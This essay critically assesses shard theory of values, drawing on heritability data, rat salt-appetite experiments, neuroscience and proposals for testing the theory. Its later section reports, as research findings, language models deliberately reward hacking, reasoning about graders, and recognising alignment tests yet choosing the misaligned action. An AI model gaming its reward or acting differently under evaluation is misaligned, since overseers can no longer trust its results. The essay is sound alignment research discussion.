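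Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a population comes from genetic differences, not how much genes contribute to building the trait. Genes build legs, but the number of legs has a heritability close to zero because nearly everyone is born with two and most exceptions come from accidents. Conversely, playing basketball could be quite heritable because height is, even without a gene for basketball.

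Pope was surprised that anyone read shard theory as a blank-slate theory. He guessed that genes explain about 50 percent of the variation in a typical trait, including values, which is almost exactly Miller's average. He saw the theory as a claim about how genes can influence values, and thought it ruled out only extreme genetic determinism.

Turner's example was mathematical ability, which is heritable too. Our ancestors had little use for mathematics, so evolution probably didn't build a circuit for it. Genes more likely affect it through learning settings, such as how readily connections change in the brain areas people come to use for mathematics, or through the way neurons first connect at random. Similarly, the scale of an artificial network's random starting weights affects how well it learns without giving it any particular skill. Turner expects the heritability of biases to have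 similar explanations.

Miller also objected that if genes set up a reward system before birth and experience does the rest, heritability should fall with age. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 percent in infancy to about 80 percent in adulthood, and that of helpful behaviour rises between the ages of 2 and 7. Byrnes wasn't surprised by this, because he expected people with similar reward systems to gradually find their way to similar lives. He imagined a girl called Alice whose reward system would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her, but who first hears them as an adult and finds that they suit her. The reward system can also change as the body matures, as it does at puberty, which could explain why some heritable preferences appear late.

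Miller also thought the argument about locating concepts would wrongly rule out the evolution of hearts and spines. Nothing copies their adult design back into the genes, yet evolution shapes them by keeping whichever genetic variants happen to build better ones. Turner and Pope agree that evolution can favour people who avoid dying, and ask what the favoured genes do in a developing brain. A commenter contrasted the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with an abstract fear of death, which depends on a great deal of learning. Miller answered that a genetic recipe, such as the one for a finger, can work even if it is too complicated for anyone to understand.

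A figure like 0.49 doesn't separate the two views, since both sides expect it. Genes with very narrow effects would be better evidence. One reader suggested looking for a gene that changes how its carriers think about seeking power and has no other visible effect. Such a gene would suggest that genes can control specific concepts, because genes that act through learning settings should usually affect many traits at once. Geneticists mostly find thousands of variants with tiny effects, each influencing several traits. Turner's explanation implies this pattern, but Miller would expect it too, because the genetics of ordinary body parts follows the same pattern. Finding a narrow gene would therefore tell us more than failing to find one.

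Researchers have also used salt to test whether an animal wants something the first time it needs it, before any reward could have taught it to.

### Inborn circuits that react to thoughts

Byrnes agrees with Turner that genes can't wire a circuit to the neurons for a particular learned concept, but he gives inborn circuits a much larger role. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), he describes predictors in and around the striatum, a region deep in the brain. Each learns to predict one inborn reaction, such as salivating or a racing heart. When someone thinks about the person they are in love with walking into the room, the racing-heart predictor becomes active and sends its output to the hypothalamus and brainstem.

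This would avoid the problem of location, because genes would have to fix only where each predictor is and what it predicts. Learning would determine which thoughts activate it. An inborn circuit could then respond to a thought about a particular person without containing a representation of that person.

If compassion works this way, as Byrnes thinks, a child doesn't have to build a concern for others out of smiles and praise alone. Byrnes guesses that describing the inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. Pope and Turner call these circuits "crude", a word Byrnes wouldn't use.

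A critic of Turner's essay reached a similar position from evolutionary history. Animals regulated hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, and the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking stranger with a weapon therefore sets off old fear reactions. Turner conceded that the essay should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that these older systems can also access abstract concepts. Nobody in the exchange supplied any for social drives.

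### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The evidence for salt is much better. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan reported an experiment on rats that had never been short of salt. Occasionally a small stick came out of the cage wall with a sound, and eight seconds later it went back in as a device sprayed intensely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats hated the spray and began to treat the stick itself as unpleasant, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

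The researchers then injected the rats with two chemicals that produce a feeling of severe salt deficiency. The next time the stick came out, without the spray, the rats went straight to it, jumped on it and gnawed it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a 2009 paper on this kind of reversal, explains that salt is a good test because laboratory animals almost never lack sodium, so the need is new to them.

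The bidding model from the juice example can show the difficulty, using invented numbers. Suppose the spray has given the stick a weight of −2.0 for approaching it, and staying away has a bid of 0. A rat then approaches with probability $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 0.12. Suppose also that another input is active only when the rat sees the stick while short of salt. The rat has never been in that situation, so the input's weight is still 0, and the injection leaves the probability at 0.12. Multiplying the old weight by some positive measure of need wouldn't help either, because the product would still be negative. Yet the injected rats approached the stick, although past reinforcement had taught them to stay away.

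Berridge's review *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes such results to the combination of what a cue predicts and the animal's current bodily state. Seawater tastes nasty to most of us but becomes rewarding to someone short of sodium, and a cue for it can change in the same way. On Byrnes's account, the rats' predictors still signalled that salt was coming, but an inborn circuit responded differently because the body now needed salt.

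Recordings from dopamine neurons support the idea that the rule is in the reward system. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the neurons' activity fell below its usual level when rats with normal sodium levels tasted salt. After the rats lost sodium, the same taste produced larger peaks in activity than sugar did. But these rats were tasting salt, whereas Robinson and Berridge's rats acted on the cue alone.

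By Pope and Turner's definitions, the attraction to the stick is a value but not a shard, because no reinforcement event had built it. The salt result goes further than the hot-stove reflex Pope allowed as an exception, because the rats were drawn to an arbitrary object whose meaning they had learned. They kept their knowledge of the stick while a change in their blood reversed what they wanted, which is close to what the minus sign does to the chess program. The result supports a limited separation between knowledge and goals, for needs that genes provide for.

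A defender of shard theory could answer that salt has its own taste receptors, so an inborn circuit can detect it without having to locate an abstract concept. This answer is compatible with information inaccessibility, the claim that the genome cannot directly locate learned concepts in the brain. The defender would have to give up only the claim that all values come from past reinforcement.

A bolder answer is that bodily need is just another context. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020), for instance, describes a framework in which the body's state changes the effect of learned associations without relearning. But a context can only activate an influence that already exists. The defender might suppose that salt in the rats' ordinary food had given them a mild liking for it, which the spray concealed, but it would be odd for that liking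 to become so strong the first time they needed salt.

A defender of shard theory could also say that the thought of salt triggered reward, which immediately reinforced approaching the stick. This still makes reinforcement the cause, but it requires accepting Byrnes's view that inborn circuits evaluate an animal's predictions.

A similar experiment, by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, favours shard theory. Hungry rats learned that a lever gave them sugar water and a chain gave them food pellets. When the experimenters later tested them thirsty, with both devices disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever more. The rats had to learn from experience that a drink is especially good when they are thirsty.

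Byrnes thinks the difference is mostly about time. The salt arrived the instant the stick went back in, but after pressing the lever a rat had to walk to the sugar water and open a flap. He proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade within seconds or after a few intermediate steps, while a learned sense of how well things are going works over much longer delays and more steps. For example, someone whose crush wants them to get a proper job first may spend an evening spell-checking a cover letter without their heart racing. If Byrnes is right, the salt experiment is a strong counterexample to the claim for immediate bodily needs but a weak one for long-range values such as honesty, where learning has to sustain motivation over many steps.

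### Where in the brain people value things

The 2024 review argues that valuing is spread across the brain. When a child drinks juice, dopamine neurons in the midbrain send signals to the amygdala (emotion), the nucleus accumbens (motivation) and the prefrontal cortex (planning), and most of these areas send signals back. This fits the claim that reinforcement changes many decision-making computations, and such a circuit has no obvious place for a single stored objective.

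The review gives less support to the claim that values are about concepts. Conditioning can make people reach for something they have no concept of, and it needn't give them one. In a 2016 experiment, participants looked for circles of a given colour, and some colours earned them money. Those colours later caught their attention automatically, and more so in people who released more dopamine. Reward created this contextual influence, but it seems closer to a reflex than to a plan about money. Pope and Turner's definition covers both reflexes and plans, so the result doesn't contradict it.

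The review mainly criticizes shard theory for neglecting top-down influences, such as deciding to concentrate on a lecture or to leave a colleague's juice alone. Shard theorists can reply that shards for health or for getting on with colleagues produce such decisions. The review also points out that people learn most of the concepts behind their long-term plans from others, by imitation and instruction.

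*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) proposes that human values are mainly concepts expressed in language, which the cortex learns by prediction and stores in webs of association. Simple reward signals then bind these concepts to behaviour. On this view, reward would explain why a value motivates someone, but most of the value's content would come from what they had heard and read. The essay draws heavily on Byrnes and shard theory, and warns that much of its detail is almost certainly wrong.

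## What would count as evidence for the theory

It is honest for an author to warn that much of an essay's detail is wrong, but readers still need a way to find out which parts. Some critics of shard theory think it is false, but more complain that they can't tell what evidence would show that it is false.

### Nine claims and no definition

Chan's summary of December 2022 is still the handiest list of what the theory claims. Chan was not on the team and expected to have misrepresented it in places. The nine theses, slightly reworded, are:

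1. Agents are well described as collections of shards.
2. Shards mostly care about concepts in the world model, and much less about raw sensations or reward.
3. Active shards bid for plans, in ways that past reinforcement has shaped.
4. The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues.
5. Agentic shards eventually take control.
6. An agent's values depend heavily on the path its training took, and rather little on the design of its network.
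7. Trainers can reliably shape an agent's final values by varying the rewards.
8. Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment.
9. The theory is a good account of how people get their values.

The claim about goal misgeneralization is consistent with agents learning unintended goals, as they did in the coin experiments. Under this claim, trainers don't need to write a perfect reward and make the agent pursue exactly that. If they know which values a given reward will produce, they can get the values they want from an imperfect reward. Chan expected such predictions to be quite difficult in practice.

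Chan's main complaint was that nobody could say how to find a shard, even given a full description of an agent. Chan couldn't identify one in a neural network or by introspection. Worse, anyone can describe almost any behaviour as a set of contextual rules. One could describe a chess program that always computes the best move as having one rule for exposed kings and another for undefended pawns. If that counts as having shards, every agent has them, and the claim that an agent has shards is uninformative.

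Pope and Turner mean more than this, because they think different shards care about different things. That makes it important where one shard ends and the next begins. A reader of their founding essay asked how many neurons a shard contains, whether those neurons fire together, and whether training can move a neuron from one shard to another. Their definition of a shard doesn't answer these questions.

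The definition of a shard also varies. The forum's reference entry, *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, describes shards as contextually activated computations that steer behaviour, and that description omits their origin in past reinforcement. The salt-deprived rats' sudden attraction to the stick would be a shard under this definition but not under Pope and Turner's, so the looser definition removes one of the best counterexamples to the theory.

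*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) tries to make the idea more exact by restating it in machine learning terms, distinguishing *direct* from *amortised* methods. A direct method works out the best action each time, as the chess program does. An amortised method stores what worked before and reuses it, like a driver who turns left at the church because that has always been the way home. Policy-gradient algorithms are amortised, and on this reading a shard is a cached behaviour. The essay also raises the harder question of why the cache would split into separate pieces at all.

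Leon Lang, who wrote a breakdown of the theory while on a training programme for alignment researchers, described one possible answer. Each shard computes its preferences on its own, most shards are inactive most of the time, and the last layer of the network adds up the results. One could write the total score for an action $a$ in context $c$ as

$$\ell(a, c) = \sum_i g_i(c)\, b_i(a),$$

where $g_i(c)$ is how active shard $i$ is in that context and $b_i(a)$ is its bid for the action.

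This version predicts that the effects of disabling independent circuits add up. If disabling one circuit lowers the score for reaching by 2.0 and disabling another lowers it by 0.5, disabling both should lower it by 2.5. A drop of 4.0 would mean that the two circuits depend on each other and the description is wrong. Lang didn't know whether real networks behave like this and thought somebody should check. The maze network gives some support, since its attractions to the cheese and to the corner were at least partly separate. But a failed prediction wouldn't refute Pope and Turner, who gave no formula and never said that bids add up.

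### Explanations that come after the fact

Pope and Turner use the theory to explain several known biases. For example, people who have just eaten tend to choose fruit for a later snack, though many of them know they will want the candy bar by then. They propose that craving shards are weak in someone who is full, so more deliberate shards determine the choice. The explanation fits the result, but Pope and Turner knew the result before they had the explanation, and nobody recorded the rewards that supposedly built those shards.

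"The shard theory of human values" addresses the danger that the theory could explain any behavior by trying to show that it rules some out. Its test case is an invented claim that people reliably become timid, and easier to sell things to, around tall sunflowers. The paper looks for reinforcement that could have built such a shard and finds only pleasant associations with flowers. It concludes that the shard doesn't exist and the claim is false.

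This would be more persuasive if the claim weren't made up. If a survey had found the effect, one could quickly supply a reinforcement history to explain it, since small children lose sight of their parents among plants taller than they are, and farmers shout at people who walk into the crop. One reader suggested that the effect could come from a broader association with nature. Turner reasonably asked how that history would create timidity, but the same question applies to most of the histories in the essay.

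The theory does rule out some behavior once we know a particular person's history. For example, someone who has never had a frightening or humbling experience near sunflowers, or anything similar, shouldn't be timid around them. The essay's examples are about people in general, so they don't include predictions of this kind.

Pope and Turner also ask readers to use shards to explain why killing someone face to face is harder than killing from a distance. In a footnote, they say they couldn't find a study showing that it is harder, though they would be surprised if it weren't. Readers can come up with an explanation whether or not the effect is real, so their success is weak evidence for the theory.

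Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s are a better case. In the best-known version, about two thirds of the participants followed an experimenter's orders to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. Pope and Turner suggest that most people grow shards for obedience and cooperation, perhaps because parents and teachers rewarded them for obeying, and that an authority figure and an official-looking procedure strongly activate those shards. They say they couldn't have predicted the obedience rate, but they point out that changes to the setting changed it greatly, as one would expect of a context-dependent influence.

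Milgram's participants obeyed less when the orders came by telephone, but almost any account would predict that, not just shard theory. A utility maximiser who dislikes the disapproval of a person in the same room would also obey less by telephone. Separating the theories would require comparing people with different histories. Perhaps people from strict schools would give in more to someone who resembles a teacher, and people from military families to someone who resembles an officer.

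People often stick with a course of action because they have already put effort into it, which psychologists call the *sunk cost fallacy*. Pope and Turner explain this with shards, but report that one condition of a pigeon experiment seems to contradict their explanation. They respond that the literature on biases is so large and mixed that probably no theory explains all of it, and that they may have analysed the experiment wrongly.

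They deserve credit for mentioning the case, but it deserves more weight than they give it. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls and records the reinforcement in the task, so the relevant history is much better known than it is for Milgram's participants. The theory seems to fail when the history is recorded and succeed when it is guessed. And without an agreed way to apply the theory, its proponents can always reply that they may have applied it wrongly.

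Readers easily came up with more explanations in the same style. One suggested that depressed people listen to sad music because depression shards steer them into situations that strengthen those shards. Another proposed that grief keeps coming back after a death because every shard involving the dead person has to adjust separately. But when someone asked how simple rewards could build romantic jealousy, the answer was "I don't know", followed by a guess about imitation and bad experiences of ending up alone. That answer is a better sign for the theory than another neat explanation would have been.

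One suggestion from the same discussion comes close to a real prediction. If people prefer 500 dollars today to 505 tomorrow because promised rewards have reached them less reliably than rewards within reach, then people raised by adults who always kept their word should be more willing to wait. A researcher could measure that upbringing separately from the choice. But these people might wait simply because they expect to be paid, so the test would need a payer whom everyone knows to be reliable. If upbringing still made a difference, the cause would seem more likely to be a shard than a belief that the money will come.

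### Testing the assumptions

When asked for falsifiable predictions, Turner answered that the best way to refute the theory is to disprove its assumptions. If the brain did not learn by reinforcement, the argument would fail. If evolution had built most of the mind as specialised modules, shards would probably explain little of human values. He said the theory as a whole is harder to test by experiment, because a person's shards are so sensitive to past rewards and to what the person believed at the time. The theory allows a very wide range of values, as it should, since people's values vary widely.

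The answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but a small calculation shows its limit. Suppose someone gives the assumptions an 80 percent chance of being true. They think the shard account has a 50 percent chance if the assumptions hold and 10 percent if they don't. Their overall confidence in shards is then

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.42.$$

Refuting the assumptions would lower the theory's probability to 0.10, while confirming them beyond doubt would raise it only to 0.50. Raising it further would take evidence that shards follow from the assumptions. Byrnes, for example, accepts something close to the same assumptions but gives a different account of desire.

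A reader of the founding essay pointed out the same gap using the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo learned moves by something like prediction and learned from rare rewards how to evaluate positions, which is close to the essay's picture of a child. Its value network surely responds differently in different contexts, but so do most networks, so it is unclear what we learn by calling it a collection of shards.

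Some observations do bear on this step. One reader cited the salt experiments and the hormonal changes of pregnancy, after which an animal that has never seen young of her own immediately starts grooming them. A reply conceded that a version of the theory with only prediction and reinforcement "loses points" on both.

Small artificial networks are the natural place to test the theory, as Chan urged, because trainers can record every reward, whereas a person's reinforcement history is mostly lost. Chan suggested finding the circuit that makes a coin agent run to the right and tracking its growth across saved copies of the network. Researchers could then retrain the agent to go for the coin and see whether the old circuit shrinks, survives or changes function.

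Chan also had evidence against the claim that a network's design matters little. Researchers had trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 is 2, and worked out how they did it. The networks represent numbers with several frequencies, like clock hands turning at different speeds. A small transformer used between three and five frequencies, while a plainer network with a similar number of parameters used up to 50. The random starting weights mattered too. With the same data in every run, the original transformer settled on five frequencies, three retrained copies on four, and another copy on three. These networks only do arithmetic and have no values, so the result is only suggestive. But if the starting weights can change how a network adds, trainers should be cautious about promising which values a network will acquire.

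One critic offered to bet that Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses it in training, would learn the maze's cheese task faster than the original network did and find the cheese more often once the cheese was moved. The critic also expected future algorithms to look even more like pure reward maximisers. If the critic won, that would count against the broad claim that thinking of agents as maximisers is a mistake. It would be weaker evidence against shards themselves, since an agent that always goes to the cheese might just have a very strong cheese shard. A defender would need to say beforehand how well an agent would have to perform before shards could no longer explain its behaviour.

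### Old ideas under new names

A reviewer commenting beneath the founding essay thought that most of the theory's claims were at least approximately true, but that almost all of the true ones were already known and the new ones tended to be confused. The reviewer's example of a confused claim was the argument that the genome can't access learned concepts. The reviewer thought the rest of the theory was already in work on multi-agent models of the mind and on *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain works mainly by predicting its own inputs and correcting the errors.

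CHAI's notice listed predictive processing among the theories Pope and Turner started from. An earlier essay, *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, had combined it with multi-agent models of the mind and discussed what the result would mean for machines that try to learn human values. Another series on the mind's parts had, its writer told Chan, already described parts that send competing bids, with reinforcement helping to decide which bid wins. Chan agreed that the summary should have covered that work.

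In a popular account of the lamprey, a primitive fish, separate brain regions for mating, fleeing and so on send bids to the striatum, which lets the region with the strongest bid control the muscles. One reader thought that this similar picture, reached independently, made shard theory more likely to be right. It does support the idea of bidding, but it doesn't support the claim that reinforcement built the bidders, because a region for fleeing predators presumably evolved for that purpose.

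If shard theory restates older claims, earlier tests of those claims also count as evidence, but its new vocabulary makes them harder to find. The reviewer worried about this, and also that people on the forum earn more credit for reinventing an idea than for citing it. Turner later wrote that he had felt "gaslit" by people who said everyone already knew the theory, or that they had invented it long ago, and who didn't seem to him to understand it. He thinks shard theory is distinctive because it focuses on how interlocking heuristics gradually build up into intelligence and agency, whereas others had described networks as bundles of shallow heuristics.

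Several critics accept that a young agent is a tangle of heuristics and that a mature one might resemble a rational planner, but they say nobody has worked out how it gets from one state to the other. Turner says he has written about this, though only once in any detail.

### Judging the claims one at a time

Lang thought it was a bad question to ask whether someone agrees with shard theory, and proposed treating the theory as a collection of related claims. He found that about half of them don't mention shards. One can believe that people get most of their values from learning during their lives, or that the details of training matter more than what the reward function seems meant to encourage, without any view on shards. Lang agreed with the second of these and tentatively with the first. He was less sure of the more specific claims. He did not know, for instance, whether shards are independent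 influences that mostly stay inactive, or whether they would eventually bargain with each other and act as one utility maximiser.

Judging the theory's claims separately seems right, because evidence for the well-supported claims then isn't counted as evidence for the speculative ones, and one claim can fail without refuting the others. Lang pointed out that the definition of a shard as a set of computations that reinforcement strengthened predicts nothing by itself. Turner has said that calling shard theory a "theory" may have been a mistake.

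### From theory to experiments, and the argument over reasoning models

The *team shard status report* describes the team's early plans for experiments. In the best case, they would learn to give existing agents chosen values by varying their rewards, then examine those values inside the network. The team also had one accidental experiment, using OpenAI's Minecraft agent, but warned that it had nasty confounds and provided at most one bit of evidence, enough to move someone from even odds to two to one.

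Turner later said he stopped writing theory because he was tired of the arguments, felt he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and had come to think that more theory mattered less until he had confirmed that real systems develop several situational shards. So he "decided to just get results empirically". He counts the maze network as that confirmation, but it covers only the second half of the best case, because the team studied a network that other people had already trained and did not choose its values in advance. Turner has said that judging fairly how much the theory helped would require going back to the predictions he registered before seeing results.

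By 2025, both sides could also draw on evidence from models that write out their reasoning. In one forum discussion, a reader proposed reassessing the nine theses in light of these models. A reply called the theory a fair description of animals and present language models but "dangerously incomplete" as a guide to later ones, which might reflect, become coherent and represent reward correctly. The first reader then wondered whether this was even a criticism, since the theory already includes agentic shards taking over. But that makes the theory hard to test on this point, because it fits both a system that stays messy and one that turns into a single-minded planner. To be testable, it would have to predict roughly when the takeover happens and which shard wins.

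MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes many cases of cheating this year that look deliberate and premeditated, with more steps and more complicated ones. It cites a finding by Thaman that 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that in almost every environment the model seemed to reason about the grader, the reward or something similar. The model would often recognise a test of its alignment, deliberate at length and then choose the misaligned action anyway. These findings are hard to reconcile with shards as simple cached behaviours, but they fit easily with Pope and Turner's broader definition.

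Turner drafted a post conceding that some of his 2022 predictions were wrong, then decided that they had never been about specification gaming. He may be right, but if a theory's own author can't easily tell whether a result refutes it, other people are unlikely to be able to.

Turner's explicit conditions for being wrong are an improvement, but his forecast might hold for reasons unrelated to shards. One commenter on *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* suspected that a model in a modern training system would hardly ever stumble on a way to tamper with its reward. The commenter also doubted that anyone really expects AIs to care about literal reward, any more than people want to spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. If the commenter is right, a system that never tampers would be weak evidence for Turner's view. The o3 experiments are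 a more useful test because either result was possible.

| Claim | What would count against it | Has anyone tried? |
|---|---|---|
| Many context-dependent influences make an agent's decisions | One fixed ranking of outcomes predicts its choices across very different contexts | Partly. The maze network looked mixed, but a fixed score predicted most choices in Brown and Young's mazes, where contexts barely varied |
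| Values mostly concern things other than reward | A system trained in the ordinary way reliably takes the reward without the task | Not directly. The o3 tests found a growing preference for what graders want |
| Past reinforcement builds all values | An animal wants something before any reward could have taught it to | Yes, with salt, and the result goes against the claim for bodily needs |
| The network's design matters little | Different designs with the same training end up with different values | Only indirectly, with networks that do arithmetic |
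| Trainers can choose rewards that produce the values they want | Predictions made in advance do no better than guesses | In small agents, with some success |
| Agentic shards take over | Reflex-like shards keep their influence through long training | Chan's argument for it is a toy calculation |
| Reinforcement explains human values | A record of someone's rewards predicts their values no better than their genes or culture do | Not with records of individual people's rewards |
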